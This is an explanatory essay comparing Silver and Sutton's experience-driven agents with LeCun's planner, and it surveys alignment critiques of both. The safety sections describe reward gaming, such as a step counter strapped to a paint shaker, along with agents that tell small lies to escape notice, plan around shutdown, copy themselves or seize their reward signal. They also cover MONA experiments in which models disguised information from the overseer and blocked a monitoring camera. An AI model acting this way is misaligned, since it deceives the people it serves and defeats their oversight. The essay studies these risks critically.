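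The two sides also expect different amounts of risk-taking from an agent. Silver and Sutton want agents to find strategies that would never occur to a person, which means trying things whose results nobody can predict well. LeCun's planner chooses the action that its model predicts will have the best outcome. Its usual objective doesn't reward trying something just to find out what happens, though designers could add a term that rewards learning something new.

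This affects which problems suit each design. Someone who wants a robot to move a cup can show it a picture of the cup in its new place. An undiscovered alloy can't be pictured in advance, but a machine can measure the strength of each sample. LeCun's cost module could use that measurement too, but searching among unknown alloys also requires a good way to explore, which Silver and Sutton have thought about more. For carrying glasses through a crowded room, most people would prefer the robot that experiments less.

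### Language models that learn what actions do

Researchers have meanwhile been bringing parts of both proposals into language models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that next-token prediction can serve more than one purpose. If an agent's work is recorded as a sequence of state, action and next state, the same transformer can act as a policy when it predicts the action and as a world model when it predicts the next state.

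This suggests that ordinary pretraining already teaches some world modelling, since text describes many actions and their consequences. The same introduction cites Othello-GPT, a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, as evidence that such models can form an internal representation of the world behind the text. But texts often leave out the result of an action, and they rarely describe what the alternatives would have led to.

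Meta tried to supply the missing results for programming while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist. In *CWM*, its FAIR CodeGen team (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight transformer on records of what programs do when they run. The state is the set of variables in the program's memory, and the action is the next line of code. If price is 20 and the next line is "total = price * 3", the network has to predict that total becomes 60. The researchers recorded more than 120 million functions this way. They added three million records of software agents at work and did not remove the failed attempts, because those also show how the computer responds.

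This training came between general pretraining and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The team chose that order so that the network could already partly predict the results of its actions when it began to learn by trial and error. The finished model did well for its size on programming tests, but those scores don't show how much the records contributed, and the team calls its evidence on that point early. CWM is a world model in the sense that it predicts what follows an action, but it predicts the text of the next state token by token, unlike a JEPA.

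Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, had agents generate the records themselves. They started with demonstrations by experts, for example of how to book a flight on a website. At each step of a demonstration, the agent proposed several other actions, carried them out and recorded what happened. If it entered a date in the past, the site might return an error message. The agent then trained to predict these results with the usual penalty for predicting text:

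penalty = −log p(next state | state, action)

Trying ten alternative actions at each of 1,000 expert steps gives 10,000 more examples without further human labour. The agent learned from these examples, then went back to imitating the experts. In a second version, the agent compared its own action with the expert's, wrote an explanation of why the expert's was better, and trained on the explanation.

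Zhang and colleagues report that both versions beat imitation alone in eight kinds of environment, in some cases with half as many expert demonstrations or fewer. Agents trained this way were also stronger after reinforcement learning. The researchers place their method between Silver and Sutton's era of human data and their era of experience. It also draws on LeCun's approach, because the agent learns from the consequences of its actions without any reward. It still depends on experts, since the agent explores only one step away from situations an expert has reached.

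A world model can also be a separate program for an agent to practise in. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models on more than ten million records of agents using command lines, search engines, phones and other software. Given the history and the agent's next action, the model predicts what the computer would show. On the paper's own benchmark, where another language model compared the predictions with real results, the larger version scored 58.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, a difference too small to mean much. The training had a clearer effect, raising the smaller version's score from 47.7 to 56.4.

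The team then used the larger version as a simulator to train agents with reinforcement learning. On two tests of everyday computer work, an agent's scores rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general-purpose Qwen model was the simulator instead, the scores hardly changed. On search tasks, an agent trained in simulation reached 50.3 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent for one trained on a live search engine.

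The finding about search is surprising, because no model scored above 38 out of 100 at predicting what a search would return. The advantage probably came from the team's control over the exercise. They could tell the simulator to hold back part of an answer so that the agent had to search again, which seldom happens so conveniently with a real search engine. Agents even improved at real searches after practising in invented worlds. Javed objected to simulators because engineers have to keep building and repairing them. A language model that can simulate many kinds of software on request removes some of that work, though people still have to decide what the agent should practise.

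Two other papers describe limits of this approach. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the whole state may not fit into one prompt. The result of a command may depend on a file anywhere in a large program, and if the prompt leaves that file out, the model has to predict the result without it. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. When an agent lists the files in a folder, its next action may depend only on whether a particular file exists, but a model trained to predict the whole output also has to learn to predict file sizes and dates. MuZero avoids this by predicting only what affects the choice of action. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* proposes that the agent write down what it believes about its environment and which open questions could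 change its next action.

*WMLLM* (2026) ties prediction more closely to choice by making the language model predict how well a proposed solution will do before trying it. The model learns partly from the error in that prediction, so it still has something to correct when it proposes a good solution for bad reasons. The method is for optimisation problems in which the agent can test a proposal and get a result, so the paper doesn't show that it would work where results are slow or unclear.

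LLM-JEPA borrows from LeCun's proposal more directly. According to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), it treats a description in words and the matching piece of code as two views of the same thing. One pair might be "lines that end in a digit" and the search pattern "[0-9]$". In outline, training adds a second term to the usual penalty:

penalty = token-prediction penalty + λ × distance between the predicted and actual representation of the code

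Here λ sets the weight of the second term. The survey reports significant improvements over ordinary fine-tuning with several models, on tasks including school mathematics and database queries. The main drawback is that the method needs matched pairs, and most text has no matching second version. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) mentions a later method, STP, meant to solve this problem.

*ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) reports another weakness, which is that bringing the two representations close together doesn't guarantee accurate or stable predictions. A model that stored earlier training pairs and returned to relevant ones as it learned beat LLM-JEPA on all four sets of tasks tested. Neither method involves actions or planning. Both use LeCun's way of training a representation, but not the architecture he proposes to build around it.

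Apart from these two, the hybrids learn about consequences from text, which makes their task much easier than LeCun's. Qwen-AgentWorld receives a phone screen as a written list of its buttons and fields, so the next state is a string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and LeCun's objection to predicting video frame by frame doesn't apply. The hybrids are good evidence that language models can incorporate world modelling for software, where the state is already written down. They provide little evidence about robots, and none of them needs weights that keep changing after release or a cost function that training can't alter.

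### Paradigm shifts as a route to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues consider what might follow AI of roughly human ability. They take superintelligence to mean a system more capable than a large organisation of people, and they describe four routes to it: developers could keep scaling up existing methods, developers could find a new paradigm, many AI agents could work together, or AI systems could speed up the research that produces their successors. Several of these could happen at once, and progress on one could help the others.

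Scaling is the easiest to forecast. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. These multiply to about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold increase in effective computation each year. They consider the timing and effects of paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict, but expect a shift mainly if researchers reach the limits of extending current methods.

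Silver and Sutton's proposal spans more than one of these routes. Genewein and colleagues treat agent-generated data as a way to keep scaling when human text runs short, continual learning as an evolution of the current paradigm, and pretraining by reinforcement learning as a paradigm shift. They discuss AlphaZero under AI that improves itself. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), which draws on their four routes, counts search at the time of use as part of a paradigm shift, whereas Shah and colleagues had put search at the centre of the current paradigm.

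The difference in definitions also explains an apparent reversal at Google DeepMind. In 2025, Shah and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to superhuman AI within the current paradigm. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues reported a fairly broad consensus that the current paradigm isn't enough even for human-level AI. Shane Legg, Allan Dafoe and Samuel Albanie co-wrote both documents. The 2025 document used "current paradigm" to mean learning and search in general, while the 2026 one used it to mean a transformer with frozen weights. Researchers are already trying to add what such a transformer lacks.

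Genewein and colleagues agree with LeCun and Sutton that today's models lack something important, and they include continual learning and better world models in their list of what is missing. Unlike LeCun and Sutton, they expect that much of it can come from extending present systems. If AI research itself becomes largely automated, language models might also help design their replacements, in which case they could be superseded without ever having reached a limit.

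## Whether the reward or cost function can keep such agents safe

Silver and Sutton want people to be able to change an agent's reward while it works, and LeCun wants a safety cost that nothing can change. Each side presents its design as a reason to expect safe agents. Byrnes, who works full-time on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that the field will eventually move from language models to agents of this kind, but argues that neither design would make them safe.

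### The two plans

Silver and Sutton's plan relies on correcting the reward function after mistakes. If the designers get it wrong, the agent will misbehave, people will object, and their objections will change the function. In their example, the reward for a machine that makes paperclips would change at the first signs of human concern, long before the machine had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another. A manager who finds staff gaming a sales target, for instance, will replace the target. They also expect an agent to notice when it is causing distress and to change its behaviour.

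Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that learning from experience will increase some risks. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

LeCun's planner would carry out only actions whose predicted outcomes satisfy its objectives, including safety terms that he calls guardrails. Users can sometimes get around a language model's safety training with the right wording, but wording couldn't remove a guardrail, because the agent didn't learn it from examples. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, collects what LeCun's paper specifies about these terms. The cost might be high near a fire or when the agent is holding a dangerous tool, and low when people nearby are happy. LeCun wants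 the terms to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift.

Both plans improve on the machine in the older paperclip stories, which has one fixed goal and no safety terms.

### Gaming the step counter

Specification gaming means obtaining a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Van Roy (2025) introduces it in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, and its boat kept catching fire, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

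In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes looks for similar openings in Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could gain by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose the user wears a separate step counter, so that the shaker doesn't affect the readings for sleep and heart rate. With the weights from the earlier example, the rewards are:

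| Plan | Recorded steps (thousands) | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 14 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Gentle | 9 | 11.8 | 18.4 |
| Gentle, with the counter on a shaker | 60 | 62.8 | 38.8 |

The user's complaint reversed the order of the two honest plans, but the shaker wins both times. The gentle plan with the shaker differs from the ordinary gentle plan only in its recorded steps, so its advantage is

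w₁ × (60 − 9) = 51w₁

which is positive whenever the weight on steps is positive. The same is true of the hard plan, where the shaker adds 46w₁. Changing the weights can therefore change which plan is best, but the best plan will always include the shaker.

Setting w₁ to zero would remove the incentive, but also the agent's reason to encourage walking. The agent could then try to raise the sleep reading instead, and Byrnes suggests that it might drug the user to do so. He also describes an agent that forces the user to exercise forever and prevents anyone from turning it off. This would take far more power than tricking someone into misplacing a step counter, but both would raise the same reward.

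### A learned goal that departs from the reward

Even with a perfect reward function, an agent could choose bad plans, because it compares them using a learned value function that may be wrong. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations.

Suppose the recipient's desk has a blue lamp throughout the delivery robot's training. The value function may learn to assign a high value to blue lamps. If someone then moves the lamp to an empty office, the robot will take the parcel there because the value function predicts a reward of 10. The robot receives no reward, so its estimate falls and it does better next time.

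Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues tested for this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. It had learned to go right, although it had always been rewarded for getting the coin. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure less common.

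More varied training therefore helps, as long as the designers know what to vary. Continual learning also helps. Byrnes acknowledges in a reply to a commenter that an agent that never stops learning soon corrects most of its mistaken estimates, but he worries about actions that can't be undone. If the value function wrongly favours a plan in which the agent copies itself to another computer or rewrites its own reward function, correcting the estimate afterwards won't bring the agent back under control.

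His clearest example is people. Many avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some alcoholics take disulfiram to make drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their reward function to suit their existing goals. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer who relies on the reward function to control an agent would not want the agent to do the same.

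### Corrections that the agent can foresee

Researchers already deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, and if they dislike what it does, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and start again. This works on the boat because the agent controlling it has no representation of its programmers. Byrnes expects the approach to keep working for some time and to produce profitable products.

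A more capable agent can predict what the programmers will do. Take the fitness weights after the complaint, a period of 100 days, and no discounting. The honest gentle plan earns 18.4 a day, or 1,840 in all. An agent that puts the counter on a shaker earns 38.8 a day until the user notices. If that takes three days, after which it has to return to the honest plan, its total is

3 × 38.8 + 97 × 18.4 ≈ 1,901

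Now suppose the agent adds just enough false steps to report a believable 15,000 a day. The user never notices, and the agent earns 20.8 a day, for a total of 2,080. An agent that can foresee the user's reaction will choose the small deception over the large one. A heavy penalty for discovered cheating would make the small deception even better by comparison.

The trial-and-error correction that Silver and Sutton propose depends on people noticing what has gone wrong. In this example, it removes obvious cheating but leaves the cheating that people miss. Byrnes further argues that an agent whose goals differ from its programmers' will plan around being shut down or edited, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might behave well while it gathers resources and looks for a way to copy itself elsewhere.

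This requires an agent that plans well in the real world over long periods, which Silver and Sutton want to build. The agent must also evade human detection from its first serious attempt. Less capable agents would presumably try and fail first, giving developers a warning. Byrnes expects developers to treat such a warning as another bug, train away the visible behaviour and think they have solved the problem.

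### Choosing among flawed rewards

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, an upper level adjusts the reward function based on the user's satisfaction. Byrnes finds their description vague and interprets it as two buttons, marked "good" and "bad", and a small learning system that uses them to set the weights on 100 measurements, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. He argues that if every setting of those weights leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, it doesn't matter how well the system chooses among them. The shaker is a small example, since it increases the reward whenever the weight on steps is positive.

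Silver and Sutton's proposal is more flexible than a list of weights. Their reward network receives all of the agent's exchanges with the user and the environment, so it could learn to give no credit for steps recorded on a paint shaker. But the agent would still gain from any form of cheating that the network didn't recognise. Byrnes invites readers to write down any such scheme in detail, and promises to show how an agent could game it. His offer doesn't prove that every scheme can be gamed, but Silver and Sutton's essay doesn't describe theirs in enough detail to test his claim.

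If the user's feedback is the agent's overall objective, as Silver and Sutton also suggest, the agent would have no reason to resist a change in the weights, because the change would help it satisfy the user. But it would have a reason to influence the feedback. Silver suggested in the podcast that an agent could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness. Byrnes replies that it could also get a higher score by forcing people to give the right signals, or by altering people so that they give them.

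### Agents that take over the signal

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) give a more formal version of this worry in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 rating how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Because the box is always right, the designers have no difficulty specifying what they want.

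The agent has to work out from experience what produces its reward. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera records. Every observation fits both hypotheses as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent can tell them apart by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

A rough calculation shows why the agent might try this. Suppose it earns 0.6 a day and has 1,000 days left. If the camera hypothesis is right, the card raises its reward to 1 a day, a gain of 400 in total. If the box hypothesis is right, suppose that the experiment wastes a day and costs it 0.6. If p is the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, the test is worthwhile when

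400p > 0.6(1 − p)

or when p is above about 0.15 per cent. Once the test has succeeded, the agent would want to keep the card in place, and would put effort into stopping anyone from removing it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do this, with catastrophic results for people who needed the same resources or tried to interfere.

The conclusion depends on six assumptions. The first four are that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person does, rationally weighs the benefits of learning against the drawbacks, has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended, and loses little by testing its hypotheses. The other two are that an agent with many possible actions probably has some way to take control of the signal, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will defeat people who try to stop it.

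Designers have the best chance of changing the third assumption. Byrnes himself doesn't think agents necessarily want the reward signal. In his exchanges with commenters, he argues that an agent comes to want the noticeable events that have usually come just before a reward. If people reward an agent by pressing a red button, it will probably want someone to press the button. It might know about the wire behind the wall and still have no interest in cutting into it, just as a person can understand how cocaine works without wanting any. This may be little comfort to the people in charge of the button, since the agent would still want to seize it.

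### A guardrail that depends on a prediction

LeCun's guardrails don't use feedback from people, so an agent can't weaken them by manipulating its users' ratings. But the guardrails apply to predicted outcomes. In the earlier example, an agent on a line moves from 0 towards 3 in two steps, each of length 1 or 2. Its designer might add a penalty of 10 for landing in the puddle at 2.

| Plan | Predicted positions | Distance cost | Puddle penalty | Total |
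|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, then 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| (1, 2) | 1, then 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 2, then 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (2, 2) | 2, then 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The planner chooses (1, 2), which has a predicted cost of 0. But if the ground is slippery and the first move takes the agent one place further than the model predicts, the agent lands in the puddle. If it then follows the rest of the plan, it ends at 4 with a total cost of 11, as high as any option it rejected. If it instead checks its position and replans after the first move, it can move by 1 and still make the delivery at 3, but it has already been in the puddle.

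LeCun's claim that the planner can only produce actions that satisfy its guardrails is therefore true of the outcomes the model predicts, but it is true of the actual outcomes only if the model is accurate about the chosen action. A planner tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts to be better than they are. A wider safety margin would help with small errors, such as a slip of one place, but not with a danger that the model doesn't represent at all.

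A penalty also discourages an action without forbidding it. If failing to reach 3 carried a penalty of 20 and the only route went through the puddle, the agent would accept the puddle's penalty of 10. The designer could make the guardrail an absolute limit instead, but then the agent might find no permissible plan and have to stand still, which is dangerous in some settings, such as on a motorway.

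Another problem came up in the discussion below Byrnes's post on LeCun's design. The cost module is supposed to stay fixed, but it reads a representation that keeps changing as the agent learns. Suppose the second number in the representation stands for temperature, and a guardrail keeps it below 60. If further training moves temperature to the fifth number, the guardrail will still limit the second number, which no longer stands for temperature.

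One commenter suggested that the world model should change as slowly as the cost module, perhaps hardly at all within any five-year period, so that people could keep up with it. This would give up much of the adaptability that makes a learning agent attractive. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to LeCun's design.

### Hunger, curiosity and kindness

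LeCun's paper suggests built-in drives resembling hunger, pain and curiosity, and Byrnes argues that all three would work against human control. A robot penalized for a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. One penalized for damage has a reason to avoid people who might damage it, and a curious one has a reason to get away from people who give it nothing new to do.

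This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as resources and staying switched on. Byrnes argues that removing the three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot that wants to design a better solar cell also needs to stay switched on. And curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all.

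LeCun also proposes social drives, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. He doesn't explain how to write them as code, so Byrnes fills in a plausible method. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with people?
- Are people nearby experiencing joy?
- Is it in their company?
- Is someone praising it?
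- Is anyone in pain?

A network learns to predict the scores, then becomes part of the cost module with its weights frozen. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip so that they thank it constantly. It might score ten for each of the first four questions and almost zero for pain, while a good conversation over lunch would score lower overall.

The network learned from scenes that the robot's cameras had already recorded, and nobody knows what score it will give to a scene unlike any of them. The critic, which estimates future costs, has the same weakness. An agent that searches a very large number of plans for the lowest cost will also favor any plan that either network wrongly scores as excellent. Engineers don't yet know how to make neural networks reliable against such a search.

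The test systems built from LeCun's ideas can't show whether Byrnes is right, because they plan towards goal images and have no social drives. Byrnes admits that his version of the drives is also a guess. He thinks a better method probably exists, because human brains somehow produce kindness. He objects that LeCun treated the question as a detail to settle later, when it may take longer than everything else in the design.

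### What the designers and other critics reply

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, but his talks explain his general position more fully. In one that Byrnes quotes, he asks why people are already worried about AIs that don't yet exist, and whether the threat comes from the machines or from people's distrust of anything unfamiliar. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that, speaking in the city that September, he called fear of AI exaggerated and blamed organisations and people who benefit from that fear. He also rejects the assumption that people should always keep control. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in 2023 that giving advanced agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary.

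Sutton is right that people often fear strangers without good reason. But his essay with Silver makes detailed predictions about agents that don't exist yet, and Byrnes asks only that he reason about those agents' motives in the same way. Sutton's case for autonomy is about what should happen, so it doesn't establish whether an agent with a given reward function would treat people well.

A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that agents such as AlphaZero became superhuman in games whose rewards they could not cheat. In open-ended work, an agent that cheats on its reward stops improving at the real task. It might, for example, write papers that look impressive but contain nothing of value. The commenter argued that developers would therefore have to solve specification gaming to build very capable agents, and that the solution would also help make them safe.

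Byrnes disagreed because people can often judge a result without understanding how the agent achieved it. Someone who doesn't know how to make an umbrella can still tell whether one keeps the rain off. A company could ask an agent to earn a billion dollars and press a reward button only after the money had been in the bank for some time. If the agent could learn from such rare and delayed rewards, this would make it very capable. The arrangement would be safe only until the agent could seize the button.

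The commenter objected that waiting for people to check the results would remove much of the value of automation. The commenter also thought that agents could do reliable safety research, because checking an answer is generally much easier than finding it. Byrnes disagreed, pointing out that experts have argued about AI safety for years without convincing one another, which suggests that they can't easily recognise a correct answer.

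Another commenter pointed out that the danger depends on when reward gaming becomes a serious problem. If it stops agents from automating AI research, developers will have to deal with it. If it causes serious trouble only after agents have automated safety research, those agents can help fix it. The dangerous case is in between, when agents can do research that makes AI more capable but can't yet do trustworthy safety research.

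LeCun doesn't think intelligence by itself brings a desire to dominate, and he considers detailed arguments about controlling human-level AI speculative until someone has a design for such AI. He treats safety as an engineering problem like making aircraft reliable, which engineers do by testing parts, adding backups and learning from failures. He also compares guardrails to laws, which societies have long used to steer people's behaviour. A critic commenting on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023) found this unconvincing, because people break laws all the time and many governments pass bad ones.

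That criticism is too hasty, since laws can be useful without being perfect. The comparison is weak for a different reason. Laws work partly because police and courts can overpower almost anyone who breaks them, and because most people would object to murder even if it were legal. LeCun's agent would need equivalents of both. The comparison with aircraft is better for present systems and for an agent that makes honest mistakes. But an agent, unlike an aircraft, might know when it is going to be inspected. Engineers also learned from aircraft crashes by investigating them, and an agent's failure might leave no one able to investigate.

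### Research on reward functions

Byrnes (2025) complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can reverse an agent's behaviour. If AlphaZero's programmers had given it +1 for losing and −1 for winning, it would have become superhumanly good at losing.

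One of his examples is a penalty for lying. A reward function can penalise only detected lies, so in practice it penalises getting caught. If a lie adds 2 to the agent's reward and detection subtracts 10, lying raises its expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 20 per cent. The agent can then increase its reward by lying less often or by getting better at avoiding detection.

*Reward Function Design*, a companion post, calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on what an agent does and on the state of the outside world. Byrnes believes that nearly all rewards in use are of this kind, and that they would all eventually lead capable enough agents to misbehave in secret. He looks to human brains for an alternative. People can feel pride or shame by imagining what a friend would think, even when nobody will find out. He suspects that the brain's reward system responds to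 some of what a person is thinking, and would like to build a reward function that does the same.

Such a reward would need a reliable way to read an agent's thoughts. It could also give the agent an incentive to think in ways that the reward function fails to recognise, which would make the reading less reliable. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved this.

He also describes a dilemma over how closely an agent's goals should follow its reward. If learning continues until the value function matches the reward function perfectly, the agent will exploit every error in the reward. If learning stops early, the agent may keep a goal that formed by accident. Stopping learning selectively might help, but someone would have to know which goals to preserve.

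*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* uses mathematics to ask how similar two goals must be for an agent to pursue one safely in place of the other. If an agent's reward is never more than ε away from what people really want, the outcome with the highest reward is at most 2ε worse than the best one available. This guarantee is useful but difficult to obtain, because ε has to cover every outcome the agent could bring about. The fitness reward might be accurate to within 1 point on ordinary days, but the shaker would still add more than 20 points for steps that nobody took.

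A commenter on Byrnes's proposal doubts that any single number, however cleverly designed, can be safe to maximise in an open-ended environment. On this view, the reward function is only one part of the solution, along with training data, limits on what the agent can do, and ways to inspect its reasoning.

### MONA

Another approach is to leave the reward imperfect and limit how far ahead the agent has a reason to plan. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is a training method from Google DeepMind. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues presented it in *MONA* (2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. In MONA, its credit is only

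immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges in advance whether the action will probably be useful in the long run. Suppose the fitness agent asks the user to hand over the step counter for calibration, and then puts it on a shaker. The request earns nothing today but adds 20.4 points a day for the next ten days. With almost no discounting, ordinary training gives the request about 204 points of credit. MONA gives it only the overseer's approval, which might be −5 if the overseer sees no good reason for the request, so the later points can't make such requests more likely.

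Farquhar and colleagues tested the method, MONA, in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. In another, a model assessed loan applications in two stages, and the reward favoured decisions biased by nationality. The model learned to pass the applicant's nationality from the first stage to the second in a disguised form. MONA prevented both problems.

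The third setting was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera was meant to end the session when it detected one going in. The ordinary agent used a box to block the camera's view and then collected more rewards. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

These experiments are good evidence that MONA can block cheating that takes several steps to set up, but the tasks were small and the researchers designed them to allow that kind of cheating. MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step or from finding an action that fools the overseer directly.

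MONA's main drawback is its reliance on approval, which is close to what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. They want agents to discover good strategies that people would have rejected. MONA is meant to prevent agents from learning strategies that people can't see the point of, because some will be harmful. An overseer who stops the calibration trick might also stop a Spanish tutor from using an odd but effective exercise. Byrnes accepts that MONA would be safer, but agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable agents probably need long-term goals.

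### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, proposes building AI that is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a system called Scientist AI that explains the world and answers questions about it but has no goals of its own. Cohen also wrote about agents that take over their reward signal. Compared with LeCun's design, Scientist AI would keep something like the world model but leave out the actor and the cost module.

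It has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions. It doesn't settle on a single theory but averages over them:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(answer given the theory) × P(theory given the data)

In the puddle example, suppose one theory, with a probability of 80 per cent, holds that the ground is dry, and another, with 20 per cent, holds that the first move will slip by one place. A planner that relies only on the more likely theory expects plan (1, 2) to stay dry. Averaging over both theories gives that plan a 20 per cent chance of landing in the puddle. The other three plans are worse, at 80 per cent or more.

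Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high. With a limit of 5 per cent, it would reject all four routes past the puddle, and the agent would have to wait or ask for help. The guardrail accounts for the world model's uncertainty, which the simple version of LeCun's planner ignores. Scientist AI is also meant to treat a statement in its data as something a person said, which may be false, and to try to explain why they said it. A language model, by contrast, learns in pretraining to predict the statement whether or not it is true.

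Nobody can list every theory of the world, so a real system would have to approximate the sum over theories and might leave out an important one. People would also have to define harm well enough for the system to estimate its probability. Small risks would add up too. If an agent took 10,000 independent actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result would be 63 per cent.

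Scientist AI would also lack much of what Silver and Sutton hope to gain from experience. It could suggest an experiment on a new alloy, but a person or a separate agent would have to carry it out. A company that wanted to replace its workers would still prefer an agent. The company could build one with a short program that uses Scientist AI to find which of a thousand plans would probably make the most money, carries out that plan, and repeats the process.

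## What a change of method would do to the case for catastrophic risk

An agent with a badly written reward function isn't necessarily dangerous. OpenAI's racing boat circled its lagoon without hurting anyone. The general argument that AI could cause a catastrophe needs four premises:

1. Capability: developers build AI that plans and acts in the real world better than people do.
2. Goals: they can't reliably give it the goals they intend.
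3. Power: the goals it has instead give it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off or changing it.
4. Correction: people notice the problem too late, or can't stop the system once they have noticed.

The probability that all four premises hold is the product of their probabilities, each estimated as if the earlier premises were true. Estimates of 90, 40, 60 and 50 per cent give 11 per cent. If a new method raised the probability for goals to 95 per cent and for correction to 90, and left the other two at 90 and 60, the result would be 46 per cent.

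Published estimates of the risk differ even more widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, and that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, gives Byrnes's figure as 90 per cent, which would require the four premises to average about 97 per cent each. These figures are personal judgements rather than calculations from data. Byrnes's is so high partly because he expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous, and the threat to come from what replaces them.

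| Premise | Language model with reinforcement learning | Experience-driven agent | LeCun's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Disputed, beyond what people already know | Superhuman discovery is the aim | Human-level skill in the physical world is the aim |
| Goals | Human-like habits from pretraining, which later training may erode | A reward function and a learned value function, with little or no human prior | Hand-written costs and a trained critic |
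| Power | Depends on how long its tasks last | Strong, if it pursues goals for months or years | Weak on short tasks, stronger on long ones |
| Correction | People can read much of its reasoning and test fixed weights | Reasoning may be unreadable, and weights keep changing | Predicted costs are on record, but predicted states are lists of numbers |

A change of method would matter most to the premises about goals and correction and least to the premise about power. A robot that moves a cup in 25 steps has no use for money, but an agent that must keep a company profitable for ten years does, whether or not it is a language model. LeCun, Silver and Sutton all accept the premise about capability for their own designs, since each promises a system that will go beyond today's.

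### Losing the human prior

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), argues that an AI's character depends on where its skill comes from. An AI that founded a company and ran it for years would be choosing actions that it could almost never have found by chance. Byrnes sees two possible explanations for how it found them. The AI may imitate what skilled people do in similar situations, in which case it usually picks up their ordinary decency too. Or it may search for actions whose results score well on its objective, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Such a search avoids lying and theft only when they lower the score. By "ruthless sociopath" he means an agent that has no concern of its own for whether people live or die, even if it behaves politely when that serves its objective.

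Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, uses a partly made-up example to illustrate his view that language models get nearly all of their skill from imitation. The chance that a network produces a certain difficult proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after preference training and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. If the improvement is counted in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5, or 95 per cent. A user would give the later training more credit, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is almost useless.

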